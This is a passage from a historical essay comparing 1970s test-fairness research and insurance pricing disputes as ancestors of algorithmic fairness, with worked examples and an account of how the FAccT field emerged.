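Darlington preferred to make the value judgement explicit. He proposed that a college that values admitting minority students decide how many points of predicted performance it would give up to do so, and then adjust its predictions by that amount. Cole points out that if the amount is zero, this is the ordinary practice of selecting the people with the highest predictions.

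### A worked selection

A numerical example illustrates the conflict. Suppose a college considers 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. In group A, 50 applicants would succeed if admitted. The college admits 50 people from that group, and 40 of them succeed. In group B, only 20 applicants would succeed. The table compares three ways of choosing from group B. The false positive rate is the share of applicants who would fail that the college admits.

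| | Group A | Group B: 20 admitted, 12 rightly | Group B: 20 admitted, 16 rightly | Group B: 32 admitted, 16 rightly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted ÷ would succeed (Thorndike) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Share of capable applicants admitted (Cole) | 80% | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| Share of those admitted who succeed (Linn) | 80% | 60% | 80% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 10% | 5% | 20% |

If the college admits 20 people from group B and 12 of them succeed, it meets Thorndike's rule. But a capable applicant from group B has a 60% chance of admission, compared with 80% in group A, so the college fails Cole's rule. It also fails Linn's, because 60% of the people it admits from group B succeed, compared with 80% of those from group A.

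If 16 of the 20 succeed instead, the college meets all three rules. Linn's figure is always Cole's divided by Thorndike's, so a selection that satisfies any two of these rules also satisfies the third. The selection still fails equalized odds, because the false positive rate is 20% in group A and 5% in group B.

The reason is the difference in base rates, the share of each group that would succeed. In both groups the college finds 80% of the capable applicants and makes one mistake for every four right choices. It therefore makes 40 right choices and 10 mistakes in group A, and 16 right choices and 4 mistakes in group B. The false positive rate is the number of mistakes divided by the number of people who would fail, which is 50 in group A and 80 in group B. Group B has fewer mistakes spread over more people, so its rate has to be lower.

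Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general relationship, here in slightly different terms:

False positive rate = [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − share of those selected who succeed) ÷ share of those selected who succeed] × share of capable people selected

The false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%, for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5%, for group B. If the last two factors are the same for both groups and the base rates differ, the false positive rates must differ too. The only exceptions are a test that makes no mistakes and a test that selects nobody capable. The same arithmetic lay behind the 2016 dispute over COMPAS.

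A college could equalise the false positive rates by admitting 32 people from group B, but half of them would fail, compared with a fifth of those admitted from group A. This example also contradicts a claim in Petersen and Novick's 1976 article. They thought that a college could be equally successful in both groups at accepting the capable and rejecting the rest only if the base rates were equal. Hutchinson and Mitchell noticed the error. Here the college accepts 80% of the capable and rejects 80% of the rest in both groups, although the base rates are 50% in group A and 20% in group B.

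The arithmetic does not determine which difference is unjust. In admissions, a false positive is someone who gets a place and then struggles, while under a criminal risk score it is someone who would not have reoffended but may go to jail. Equal false positive rates therefore protect people from a serious harm in court, but in admissions they mostly equalize the chance that applicants who would struggle get a place. Admissions officers also never learn how many of the people they rejected would have succeeded, a problem the example leaves out.

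### Whether research stopped after 1976

Hutchinson and Mitchell write that research into quantitative definitions of test fairness "seems to have come to a halt" immediately after the 1976 issue. Elsewhere they write that the fairness movement had largely disappeared by the end of the 1970s. They quote Cole, who in 2001 called the results of the work "ultimately disappointing". Nobody had found an agreed method for deciding whether a test was fair.

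Some participants in the search for a single formula for fairness had concluded that the choice was about values, which statistics could not settle. Hunter and Schmidt (1976), in *Critical Analysis of the Statistical and Ethical Implications of Various Definitions*, sorted five statistical definitions under three ethical positions that could not all be true, and argued that no definition would work without an analysis of causes. Novick and Petersen came to doubt group parity altogether. They proposed that institutions state how much they valued equal opportunity and then make the selection with the greatest expected benefit.

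The evidence that research as a whole halted is much weaker. Many researchers had turned from selection to the test questions. Cleary and Thomas Hilton had looked for biased questions as early as 1968, and in 1979 Janice Scheuneman set out the idea now called differential item functioning, or DIF. A question shows DIF if people of the same ability but from different groups have different chances of answering it correctly. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) gives the example of a question about basketball. If women do worse on it than men of equal ability, the cause may be their experience with the sport, and the test developer can rewrite or drop the question.

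This line of work avoided a weakness in the selection rules, which all rely on an outcome such as grades or a supervisor's ratings. As *Detecting and Correcting Test Item Bias with a Logistic Response Model* explains, a fair test can look unfair if that outcome is biased. A DIF study usually compares each question with the rest of the test, which the developer controls, so it may not detect a bias that runs through every question.

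Work on biased prediction also continued. In 1999 the main American professional standards for testing gained their first chapter on fairness. Camilli reports that the standards called for researchers studying differences in prediction to calculate a separate equation for each group, much as Cleary had done, and that psychologists still widely accepted her definition. Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts (2008) discussed it in *Psychological Methods* about four decades after she proposed it.

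Concerns about fairness also influenced policy. In 1981 the United States Employment Service began ranking job applicants within their own ethnic groups, a disputed practice that Congress banned in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. In *Debra P. v. Turlington*, a court initially ruled that a high school graduation test perpetuated past discrimination.

Hutchinson and Mitchell are probably right that fewer people were inventing selection rules after 1976, but research on test fairness did not stop. They themselves describe DIF and say that test designers still use it. Even the claim about selection rules needs better support, because they give no count of articles by year, and almost any year would look quiet after 1976, when a journal devoted a whole issue to the subject. A historian could settle the matter by counting the articles that proposed or compared selection rules in several testing journals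 between, say, 1966 and 1990.

### Inherited or found again

The modern fairness rules have more than one history, and one rule has a documented route from testing to machine learning. In October 2016, Chouldechova wrote about a fairness criterion "originating in the field of educational and psychological testing", under which people with the same score are equally likely to reoffend, whatever their group. She cites researchers who had recently applied testing standards of this kind to criminal risk scores, but not Cleary or Linn, so the idea seems to have reached her through people who evaluate risk scores. The abstract of the revised version, Chouldechova (2017), no longer mentions testing, so a historian who read only that abstract might miss the connection.

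Equality of opportunity looks like a rediscovery. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) defined it much as Cole had. Under this definition, people who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one, whatever their group. The paper's review of related work covers computer science, social science and law but names no testing researcher. Six years later, Barocas and colleagues wrote that the testing papers "were re-discovered later" in machine learning. This is unusually good testimony because Hardt, an author of both works, was in a position to know, and the admission makes his own contribution look less original.

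Cole's proposal and that of Hardt and colleagues have two similarities that might seem to suggest copying. Both use the name "equal opportunity", which Cole used in calling hers the "equal opportunity model". But the phrase is common in American law and politics, and Hardt and colleagues quote a White House report that called for "equal opportunity by design". The other similarity is more specific. Cole recommended her rule partly because it made the selecting institution responsible for improving its predictions, and Hardt and colleagues wrote that theirs moved the burden of poor predictions from disadvantaged groups to the decision maker.

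That argument follows from the rule itself, however. If a test predicts badly for one group, an institution has to select more people from that group to find the same share of its capable members, and the institution then has to absorb the extra failures. Anyone who worked through an example would notice this. Both papers also estimated how much the institution would lose. In one of Cole's cases, the share of selected people who succeed falls from 88% to 81% when an institution adopts her rule instead of one that equalises its risk. Hardt and colleagues calculated that a lender using credit scores would keep 92.8% of its maximum profit.

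People often discover results like these independently, because the mathematics involves only a few quantities and people who ask similar questions about them tend to write down the same formulas. Chouldechova notes that Kleinberg and colleagues independently reached the same conclusion about error rates at about the same time. Cole observed in a footnote that her rule satisfied one of Darlington's formulas, which he had arrived at for a different reason.

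The remaining matches have so far been shown only to be resemblances. Guion's definition is close to individual fairness, but Hutchinson and Mitchell give no evidence that Dwork and colleagues had read him. Their 2019 study gave machine-learning researchers an easy way to learn about the testing work, so later borrowings need a different explanation from earlier ones. Hutchinson and Mitchell complained that machine learning had nothing like DIF. *FairTree* (2026) introduces a method for finding groups that a model treats differently, and acknowledges its similarity to Rasch trees, which testing researchers use to find questions that behave differently across groups. This method is an inheritance from testing research, whether or not the 2019 study prompted it.

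### What the parallel predicts

The rules conflict for arithmetic reasons, so the conflict will appear wherever people select imperfectly from groups with different base rates. Anyone who had read Thorndike and Darlington could have predicted the problem machine-learning researchers encountered in 2016, and known that no new measure of the same few quantities would remove it.

Hunter and Schmidt's 1976 call for an analysis of causes in testing also anticipated later work on algorithmic fairness, in which many researchers have turned to causes. The reason, according to Suk, is that comparing error rates or test answers can detect a difference between groups but cannot explain it, however much data there is. In her account of item bias, a researcher separates the effect of group membership that runs through ability, which may be legitimate, from the direct effect on the answer, which is unfair.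 This requires a correct account of what causes what and a moral judgement about which causes are acceptable.

The parallel is a poor guide to how long the newer field will last. Hutchinson and Mitchell compare research on test fairness from 1966 to 1976 with machine-learning research since 2011. On that timetable, the machine-learning work would have halted around 2021, but in 2022 Barocas and colleagues described "explosive research activity" and thousands of related papers in five years. One earlier field is not enough to establish a normal lifespan, and research on test fairness did not end. If testing is any guide, researchers may tire of looking for the correct definition of fairness but keep studying where unfairness comes from.

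Hutchinson and Mitchell also expected courts to begin ruling on the fairness of models, as they had on tests. Hardt and colleagues achieve equality of opportunity by setting a different cutoff for each group, which Thorndike had also been willing to do. The Employment Service's rankings had a similar effect, because applicants with the same raw score could be ranked differently depending on their ethnic group. Congress banned these rankings after ten years. A company in the United States that uses separate cutoffs in hiring could therefore satisfy equality of opportunity and still face the objection that led to the ban.

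## Comparing a rival ancestor: fairness in insurance and risk scoring

In 2019, Hutchinson and Mitchell traced algorithmic fairness to school and job tests. In 2020, Ochigame traced it to insurance and, before that, to the seventeenth century, without mentioning the testing research. Ochigame presents the short essay as a set of notes and relies mostly on books by other historians, so readers can check much of it against those books.

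### Ochigame's argument

The argument begins by defining algorithmic fairness broadly, as any use of algorithms to settle social disputes fairly, where an algorithm is any well-defined procedure that turns inputs into outputs. By this definition, English mathematicians were already practicing algorithmic fairness in the 1620s, when they drew up tables to find fair terms for farm leases, especially on Church of England land. The tables gave the present value of property that would change hands later. In 1706, during the negotiations over union with Scotland, a compound-interest calculation set the amount England would pay Scottish stakeholders to compensate for higher future taxes at £398,085 and 10 shillings.

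Probability theory also grew out of questions about fairness. In 1654 Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat discussed how to divide the stakes when a game of chance breaks off early. If one player needs one more win, the other needs two, and each is equally likely to win any round, the leader would win three times in four and so should get three-quarters of the stakes. Gottfried Leibniz hoped that philosophers would one day settle moral disputes by calculation, as accountants settle theirs. In the eighteenth century the Marquis de Condorcet and Pierre-Simon Laplace applied probability to the law, but this approach had gone out of fashion by the middle of the nineteenth.

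Ochigame then turns to insurance. In 1881 the life insurers Prudential and Metropolitan began to penalise Black customers. When civil rights activists objected, the companies pointed to differences in death rates. Julius C. Chappelle, a Black state representative in Massachusetts, proposed a bill in 1884 to forbid the practice. His opponents cited statistics of past deaths, while Chappelle and his allies based their case on what Black Americans could become once they had equality. The bill passed, and five other states passed similar ones.

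Similar methods appeared in parole and credit in the twentieth century. In the 1920s and 1930s, Chicago sociologists proposed that Illinois use regression, which predicts an outcome from several facts about a person, to help decide who got parole. Such methods spread across the country only in the 1980s. From the 1960s, credit bureaus widely adopted statistical scoring in place of reports on a borrower's "character". When lawmakers considered banning credit scorecards in the 1970s, Fair, Isaac, the company that sold them, argued that scorecards were objective and the proper way to show compliance with the law.

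In the same decade, insurers answered civil rights and feminist campaigners by promoting "actuarial fairness", the idea that each person should pay for her own risk. Ochigame concludes that algorithmic fairness is a recurring aspiration. Each time, somebody prescribes a calculation as the fair solution to a political conflict, the people affected resist, and the next attempt carries over assumptions from the last. This pattern supports the case Ochigame had already made in 2019 against corporate talk of ethics, which is a reason to check the episodes that fit it best.

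### Two ways to price the same risk

Suppose an insurer covers two groups of 100 people. Expected claims per person are 100 a year in the first group and 200 in the second.

| | Each low-risk customer pays | Each high-risk customer pays | Insurer collects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prices | 100 | 200 | 30,000 |
| One price | 150 | 150 | 30,000 |

Actuarial fairness requires separate prices for the low-risk and high-risk groups. Fröhlich and Williamson (2023), in *Insights From Insurance for Fair Machine Learning*, credit its modern formulation to the economist Kenneth Arrow in 1963. Under this formulation, a customer's premium before administrative costs should equal that customer's expected claims. Solidarity requires one price, which moves 5,000 a year from the low-risk group to the high-risk group. Separate prices still involve some sharing, because low-risk customers who never claim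 pay for those in their group who do.

Competition makes a single price hard to keep. A rival could charge low-risk customers 120 and make 20 on each, leaving the first insurer with customers who pay 150 and cost 200. According to *The Fairness of Machine Learning in Insurance* (Barry and Charpentier, 2022), this threat soon pushes insurers to divide customers by risk. Keeping a single price therefore usually requires a law or compulsory membership.

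Fröhlich and Williamson connect this to machine learning by treating a premium as a prediction of claims. Their version of calibration requires the average premium in each chosen group to equal that group's average claim. Independence requires premiums to have the same distribution in every group. Separate prices satisfy calibration but fail independence, and the single price does the reverse. No price list could satisfy both here, because calibration requires average premiums of 100 and 200, while independence requires equal averages.

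Whether a price counts as fair depends on how the insurer groups its customers. The single price of 150 is perfectly calibrated if all 200 customers count as one group. If half the low-risk customers turn out to cost 60 a year and the other half 140, the price of 100, which looked actuarially fair, makes the first half subsidise the second. The formula sets no limit on how finely the insurer should divide its customers. Fröhlich and Williamson quote the legal scholar Kenneth Abraham, "No one has a true expected loss," and argue that nobody can divide customers all the way down to the individual, since any estimate of one person's risk comes from data about other people.

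They are only partly right to suggest that the impossibility results in machine learning should not surprise anyone who knows this old conflict. The result they cite, by Kleinberg and colleagues, concerns a conflict between calibration and conditions on errors, and the dispute over premiums was not about errors of that kind. The testing researchers of the 1970s came much closer to that result.

### What happened after 1884

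Ochigame took the Massachusetts episode from a book by the historian Dan Bouk and ended the account when the bills passed. In *The Requirements of Risk*, Bouk also counts six states but calls the victory "shallow" because the insurers' reasoning that differences in risk require different treatment survived the laws and eventually undermined them. *Ending Jim Crow Life Insurance Rates* (Heen, 2009) describes how large companies got around the laws by pulling out of the states concerned, telling their agents not to seek Black customers, or discriminating in less visible ways.

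Ochigame's phrase "differential rates" is also slightly imprecise, because Prudential reduced the benefits rather than raising the premiums. It announced in March 1881 that policies held by Black adults would be worth a third less than those held by white people (Wright-Mendoza, *How Insurance Companies Used Bad Science to Discriminate*). Paying the same premium for two-thirds of the cover makes each dollar of cover cost 50% more, so the imprecision doesn't affect the argument.

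Prudential also fought the laws with statistics. It solicited a 330-page study from its statistician Frederick L. Hoffman, who set out in 1896 to prove that Black Americans were uninsurable (for background, see Wolff, 2006, *The Myth Of The Actuary*). Six years later, Hoffman was still arguing that granting equal rates would be "the height of folly", according to *Race and Mortality* (1902), a note in a medical journal. He attributed the gap in death rates to race, where others would have looked for causes in people's living conditions.

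Historians disagree about why race-based prices ended. Horan (2011), in *Actuarial Age*, a dissertation on American insurance after 1945, states that most life tables had dropped race by the 1950s because it proved an inaccurate predictor, but acknowledges in a footnote that the history is uncertain. Heen places the change between 1948, when Metropolitan equalised rates on some new policies, and the early 1960s, when the industry approved mortality tables that combined the races. Large racial differences in mortality remained throughout the 1950s. Heen's account is safer to rely on because she covers the question at much greater length and draws on company histories, civil rights archives and litigation records. In her account, insurers stopped using race because it had become indefensible, even though it still predicted deaths.

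Insurers had also ignored categories that predicted risk, so even for them, accuracy alone did not make a price fair. The effect of smoking on lifespan was known by the 1960s, but life insurers did not widely charge smokers more until the 1980s, when smoking had become less socially acceptable.

### The campaign of the 1970s

Ochigame's source for the 1970s was a forthcoming book by Caley Horan, whose dissertation is an earlier version of the same research. The dissertation begins with redlining, the practice of refusing insurance to whole neighbourhoods or charging them more. After the riots of the late 1960s, a presidential panel surveyed 3,000 homeowners and businesses in six cities and found that 30% of the homeowners and 40% of the business owners had serious problems with insurance. Women's groups later attacked the use of sex in setting prices.

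Horan confirms that insurers campaigned hard for their idea of fairness. Aetna ran more than a dozen newspaper notices titled "Our case for Sex Discrimination". C. Robert Hall, of an insurers' association, told a Senate subcommittee in 1978 that the industry measured risk and would "leave it to others to speak of discrimination and other such moral terms".

The idea was much older. *A Revolution*, an 1875 article in a medical journal, called it "simple justice" to set the healthiest people apart and insure them at the lowest rates. This too was promotion, since the writer was praising a company whose president the article called "our excellent friend". Ochigame says only that insurers "disseminated" the concept in the 1970s, which is accurate, but a reader could easily think it originated then.

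Ochigame is less convincing on why the campaigners lost. Two federal bills to ban sex-based insurance prices failed in 1983, which Ochigame attributes to the industry's promotion of actuarial fairness. But voters could have opposed the bills without any view on actuarial fairness, and Horan's evidence suggests that money mattered too. The American Academy of Actuaries estimated that the bills would cost women $360 million more a year for life insurance and $700 million more for car insurance, and save them only $106 million on health and disability cover. Time's *Sexy Premiums* reported a full-page advertisement in major newspapers asking readers to lobby Congress. The women's movement had also just lost its long fight for the Equal Rights Amendment.

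The campaigners' arguments fit Ochigame's pattern badly. Ochigame writes that affected people resist "the prescribed definitions of fairness", but Horan found that most campaigners accepted the definition and disputed the data. Critics of redlining asked for newer and more objective statistics, and women's groups wanted car insurers to charge by mileage instead of sex. In Montana, which in 1983 passed a law against pricing insurance by sex, a supporter told a Senate committee that there were "enough alternative factors other than sex", according to the legislature's minutes.

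Some feminists objected in principle to treating a woman as a member of a class. The Supreme Court agreed with them about employers' pension plans in *Manhart* (1978) and *Norris* (1983). Horan swaps the dates of these two cases.

Horan blames the defeat partly on the campaigners' failure to reject risk classification altogether. But the European Union has banned sex-based prices in every line of insurance since 2012, as Krippner (2024) notes in *Gendered Market Devices*. Its insurers still classify risks in other ways, so the American campaigners could have won without rejecting classification itself. Krippner argues that sex-based pricing survived because insurers built sex into the tools they use to price risk, and because a much older tradition of sharing risk in groups made this seem natural. If so, advertising was only part of the reason.

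### Accuracy then and trade-offs now

Ochigame also identifies a break between the 1970s and the present. Defenders of actuarial fairness treated a fair price and an accurate prediction as the same thing. Researchers on algorithmic fairness usually treat fairness and usefulness as separate aims with trade-offs between them, because they accept that a system can maximise profit or minimise risk and still discriminate.

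The contrast is useful but oversimplified. Insurers in the 1970s defended broad categories such as sex partly because they were cheap to measure. They admitted the categories were imprecise, but argued that perfect precision would put each customer in a pool of one and leave no risk to share. Thorndike and others had already separated fairness from accurate prediction in their work on tests.

The older view has not disappeared either. Ito recounts in *Supposedly 'fair' algorithms can perpetuate discrimination* that when ProPublica criticised COMPAS, the company that sold it replied that the scores were fair because they were accurate. A 2020 paper in the meeting materials of the NAIC, the association of American state insurance regulators, argued that a factor's predictive value is enough to justify it. Both views were available in both periods, and machine learning researchers mostly adopted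 the one that insurers had rejected.

### Which biases are new

Barry and Charpentier sort past objections to insurance categories into three types and ask what machine learning does to each.

| Objection | Example from insurance | With machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| The category reflects prejudice, not risk | Training manuals in the 1970s described women as unreliable workers | Actuaries choose fewer of the variables, but the data contain prejudices and gaps of their own |
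| The category is correlated with risk but does not cause it | Sex stands in for the number of miles driven | Models use many more such correlations, and people have trouble seeing them |
| The category causes risk, but charging for it is unjust | A genetic condition raises the price of health insurance | Removing the variable no longer works well, because others reveal the same information |

All three objections are old, but some have reversed. Critics used to object to the stories actuaries told to justify their categories, and now they object that nobody can tell a causal story about an opaque model. Pooling once seemed the fair response to misfortune, but many people now think it fairer to charge each person for their own behaviour. Barry and Charpentier add that insurers had not changed their pricing models much by 2022, so the last column describes what the technology makes possible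 more than what companies were doing.

Barry and Charpentier's classification of race is doubtful. Their conclusion gives skin colour in nineteenth-century life insurance as an example of a category with no connection to the risk. But death rates did differ, and the dispute was over what caused the difference and whether it could justify a penalty, so the example belongs with the second or third objection. They do describe Hoffman's reasoning as a leap from correlation to cause, though they also fault him for comparing selected populations, which they count as a bias of the first type. The distinction matters because a better dataset would remove an error of the first type but would not have answered Chappelle's objection.

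In a later summary, *Melting contestation*, Barry and Charpentier (2023) point out that mathematical measures of bias take the protected groups as given. In the insurance disputes, people had to campaign and sue before anyone recognised those groups.

### Does the long history hold together?

Ochigame's definition of an algorithm covers a table of lease values, a tax table, a rule for dividing an estate, and a risk-scoring program like COMPAS. A lease table does not sort people, and a landlord and tenant who disagree about a price can each check its arithmetic. A risk score predicts how one person will behave from records about others, and that person may never learn how the score was calculated. The definition leaves out most of what people now find troubling about risk scores.

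Ochigame acknowledges this and distinguishes the broad sense from a narrow one, in which an algorithm classifies people by risk and has to meet a mathematical condition of fairness. The conclusion that algorithmic fairness is not "a novel invention" is a problem because people who call it new generally mean the narrow sense, and lease tables cannot show that the narrow sense is old. The 1620s date also rested on a manuscript by the historian William Deringer that was unpublished when Ochigame wrote.

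Even under a stricter definition, part of the early history still holds as a history of one mathematical idea of fairness, and it doesn't depend on the lease tables or Leibniz. Pascal's share of the stakes and the actuarially fair premium are both expected values, meaning averages of the possible outcomes weighted by their probability. The idea could plausibly have passed from Pascal to insurers through the astronomer Edmund Halley, who published a table in 1693 for pricing annuities by age.

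The return of an aspiration doesn't by itself show continuity, because people may have inherited it or similar conflicts may have led them to the same solution. Ochigame claims it was inherited, and within insurance the evidence for this is good. Prudential sold policies throughout the period, and the critics remembered the earlier dispute. A 1977 guide for women's groups, which Horan quotes, pointed out that insurers had once defended race-based prices on the same grounds they later used for sex-based ones.

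The evidence for the other links is thin. By Ochigame's own account, the attempt to calculate justice had lapsed by the mid-nineteenth century. Ochigame calls parole and credit scoring "actuarial" because such systems originated in insurance, but names no person or textbook through which the method passed from insurers to the Chicago sociologists. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson developed correlation and regression around the end of the nineteenth century, and these tools could have reached insurance, parole and testing separately. The claim that affected people resist "each time" is also too strong, because Ochigame describes no such resistance to the lease tables or to Pascal, and the critics who rejected the probability of verdicts were social scientists.

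Ito tells a similar story, in which actuarial fairness spread from insurance to policing, parole, education and eventually AI. His article is based on Horan's research, and he says he was directed to Horan by Ochigame, who had worked in the group Ito ran. The accounts of the 1970s by Horan, Ochigame and Ito therefore amount to roughly one independent source.

The last step, from risk scores to fairness in machine learning, is well documented, but risk scoring mainly supplied things to criticise. ProPublica investigated COMPAS, and Hardt and colleagues tried out their definition of fairness on credit scores. Neither fact shows that researchers got their definitions from insurers.

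### What each ancestor explains

Testing is a better ancestor than insurance for the definitions of fairness. By 1976 it had close counterparts of several modern definitions, and one criterion is documented as having passed from testing to machine learning. Nothing comparable has turned up for insurance. The related work that Fröhlich and Williamson list on insurance and fair machine learning dates from 2021 onwards, when the main definitions were already in use.

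Insurance explains more about the conflict around the definitions of fairness. Test makers had commercial interests too, but an insurer that keeps customers in the wrong group can lose money to a rival within a year, so it has a strong reason to call accurate pricing fair. An insurer, or a state, can also decide to charge everyone the same, whereas a college with more applicants than places must turn people away under any rule. People who start from selection problems like college admissions tend to debate how to sort people fairly and overlook the option of not sorting them.

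Insurers could also help cause the losses they predicted. Without insurance, owners in a redlined neighbourhood could not get loans to repair their buildings, and the buildings decayed. Researchers who studied tests worried about biased measures of success, but their formulas took success as given and did not account for predictions that change the outcome.

The two histories also point to different problems with remedies. Some testing researchers concluded that statistics could not settle a choice about values. In insurance, legislators made that choice in 1884, but companies found ways around it. Metropolitan began to equalise its rates only 64 years later, under pressure from civil rights advocates and without a court order.

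## Explaining how fairness and accountability became a research field

Testing researchers had written down several of the modern fairness criteria by 1976, and insurers had been defending their idea of a fair price for about a century, but no research field formed around unfair computer programs until the 2010s. To explain the delay, a historian first needs to establish the order of events, preferably from documents written at the time.

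### From St George's to FAccT

In the 1970s Dr Franglen of St George's Hospital Medical School in London wrote a program to screen applicants. He studied how his colleagues chose people for interview and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores had a 90–95% correlation with theirs. By 1982 the program did all the school's initial selection. The application form did not ask about race, but the program inferred it from surname and place of birth, and women and people from ethnic minorities had less chance of an interview whatever their grades. Lowry and Macpherson (1988), in *A blot on the profession*, an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, reported that as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have been denied an interview purely because of their sex or race. They pointed out that the program only reproduced the staff's existing bias. Franglen adjusted the program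 by hand, but researchers today worry about the same fault in models that learn from past decisions.

Joe Collier and Aggrey Burke, the two lecturers who reported the program, were already campaigning against discrimination. In *a racist episode a necessary reminder*, Collier (2020) recalls that they had recently accused several other London medical schools of racist and sexist selection. He also recalls that Franglen, when asked about the program, replied, "It used to be worse." Collier and Burke wrote to the Commission for Racial Equality the next day. Collier was writing 34 years later, so his memory of the conversation deserves some caution, but the editorial confirms that the Commission heard from them in December 1986.

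The Commission published its finding of discrimination on 25 February 1988. When an MP asked about the case, the minister's answer covered admissions, ethnic monitoring and the Race Relations Act, but did not mention a computer (UK Parliament, *St. George's medical school*). The case may have prompted so little research in computing because most people saw it as a case about admissions. The AI Incident Database's copy of *A Blot on the Profession* incorrectly gives the year as 1998.

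Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum's 1996 paper "Bias in Computer Systems" distinguished bias that a system takes over from society, bias that comes from technical limits, and bias that emerges when people use a system in a setting its designers did not expect. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes algorithmic bias as a "fully fledged academic endeavor" by the late 1990s, which is hard to accept if a field needs regular meetings, jobs and funding. The encyclopedia also lists among the earlier work a "fairness index" from 1984, but that index measures how evenly a computer system shares a resource, such as network capacity, among its users, and has little to do with the later concern about bias.

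Discrimination-aware data mining dates from 2008, when Dino Pedreschi, Salvatore Ruggieri and Franco Turini looked for discrimination in the rules that programs extract from records. They compared how often a rule's conclusion held with and without a protected group among its conditions. If a lender turns down 25% of all applicants from one district but 75% of the Black applicants from that district, the ratio is 3. An analyst can flag any rule whose ratio exceeds a chosen limit.

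Dwork and colleagues' "Fairness Through Awareness" followed in 2012. It requires that two people be treated no more differently than they differ on a similarity measure chosen for the task. For example, if two loan applicants are 0.1 apart on that measure, their chances of approval may differ by at most 10 percentage points. Chouldechova and Roth (2018), in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, consider the measure the main obstacle, because agreeing on who counts as similar would itself require solving a hard fairness problem.

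The first FAT/ML workshop took place on 12 December 2014 at NIPS, a large machine learning conference, according to Hardt and Barocas's official listing, *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*. The conference's workshop book, NIPS (2014), places it in Montreal, as does *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014), which the data scientist Cathy O'Neil posted on her blog, mathbabe, four days after attending. However, *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* and *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) both call it a workshop at ICML, a different conference. They use identical sentences, so they count as one source. The mistake is understandable because the fifth workshop met in Stockholm in July 2018, according to FAT/ML, and ICML met there that same month.

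ProPublica published its investigation of COMPAS in May 2016. The reporters obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who was charged with new crimes over the next two years. The false positive rates were 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, COMPAS had rated 48% of white defendants and 28% of Black defendants as low risk.

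FAT*, the conference that grew out of the workshops, first met in New York in February 2018. It had 17 peer-reviewed papers and expected over 450 people, according to the press release on the ACM FAccT site. The FAT/ML workshops had been running for just over three years by then, not "over four years" as in the release. In *Gender Shades*, one of the conference's papers, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classify faces by gender. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Histories of the field now routinely include the paper, but the press release does not mention it and announces best-paper awards for two others.

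### What each explanation predicts

Writers have offered four main explanations for the field's growth. Each makes predictions about when the field grew, who funded it and what its researchers studied.

| Explanation | When the field should grow | Who should pay | What researchers should study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical diffusion | As lenders, police and courts adopt machine learning | Ordinary research funders | Models and ways to correct them |
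| Journalism and scandal | After an exposé | Funders responding to the news | The systems in the headlines |
| Civil-rights law and activism | After legal or political pressure | Public bodies and foundations | Discrimination against protected groups, and legal remedies |
| Corporate strategy | When companies fear regulation | Technology companies and their investors | Technical adjustments and voluntary standards |

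Chouldechova and Roth attribute the field's emergence to the spread of machine learning. It was once used mostly to place ads and filter spam, they write, but by 2018 it was also used to screen loan applicants, deploy police officers and inform bail and parole decisions. It had therefore become capable of serious harm, and the people who built it began to study that harm. This explanation fits with the first workshop having met at a machine learning conference.

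But programs had been making important decisions long before 2014. Lenders had used statistical credit scores widely since the 1960s, and St George's handed its initial selection to a program in 1982. The harm such programs did was not enough on its own to create a research field. The spread of machine learning probably mattered because it created thousands of researchers who could see these decisions as their own subject, but that does not explain why they organised in 2014 rather than, say, 2009.

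The first workshop came 17 months before the COMPAS investigation, so journalism did not start the field either, but it better explains the field's growth afterward. In October 2018, Chouldechova and Roth wrote that fairness had gone from "a trickle of papers" to a major subfield in the previous two years. Chouldechova and others soon explained the dispute over COMPAS mathematically. ProPublica had also released its data, so anyone could test a new method on a case readers knew from the news.

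A scandal can only have this effect if somebody is ready to take it up. The St George's case had an official finding, questions in Parliament and an editorial in a leading medical journal, but no group of computer scientists was meeting every year to discuss discrimination. Such a group existed by the time ProPublica published its story. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* correctly states that the investigation "further catalyzed" an existing interest.

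The listing for the 2014 workshop is the most direct evidence that civil-rights law and activism helped start the field. Hardt and Barocas open it with the review of big data that President Obama had ordered that January. During the review, a coalition of American civil rights groups published its *Civil Rights Principles for the Era of Big Data*, which asked for fairness in automated decisions. The review's final report warned that decisions based on big data could discriminate even when nobody intended it, and called for more "technical expertise to stop discrimination". "Our workshop takes up this call," Hardt and Barocas wrote. The listing is strong evidence because they gave this reason before anyone knew that the workshop would lead to a field.

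But anyone proposing a workshop has a motive to cite a president. Hardt had co-written "Fairness Through Awareness" two years earlier, so the report cannot have started his interest. It more likely gave him and Barocas, who studied how automated decisions could break discrimination law, an occasion to bring others together. Barocas and the legal scholar Andrew Selbst later used St George's as an example in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), which is a documented link between the London case and the new field.

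Lawyers remained prominent. The first FAT* conference met at New York University's law school, and an attendee's account, DATACTIVE's *Critical reflections on FAT* 2018*, notes that many of the committee chairs were law professors. But the law alone cannot explain why the field formed when it did, because the United States had banned employment discrimination fifty years earlier, in 1964. Officials and campaigners had begun to apply the law to automated decisions, which was possible partly because such decisions had become so common.

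### The argument about corporate strategy

Ochigame's article for The Intercept argues that corporate strategy explains the field's rise. It distinguishes no legal regulation, moderate regulation that requires technical adjustments, and restrictive regulation that curbs or bans a technology. Ochigame argues that companies accept voluntary principles and moderate rules, and promote "ethical AI", to avoid restrictions. In 2019, for example, San Francisco, Oakland, Berkeley and Somerville in Massachusetts passed bans on facial recognition, while Microsoft lobbied for milder laws with requirements such as tests for bias.

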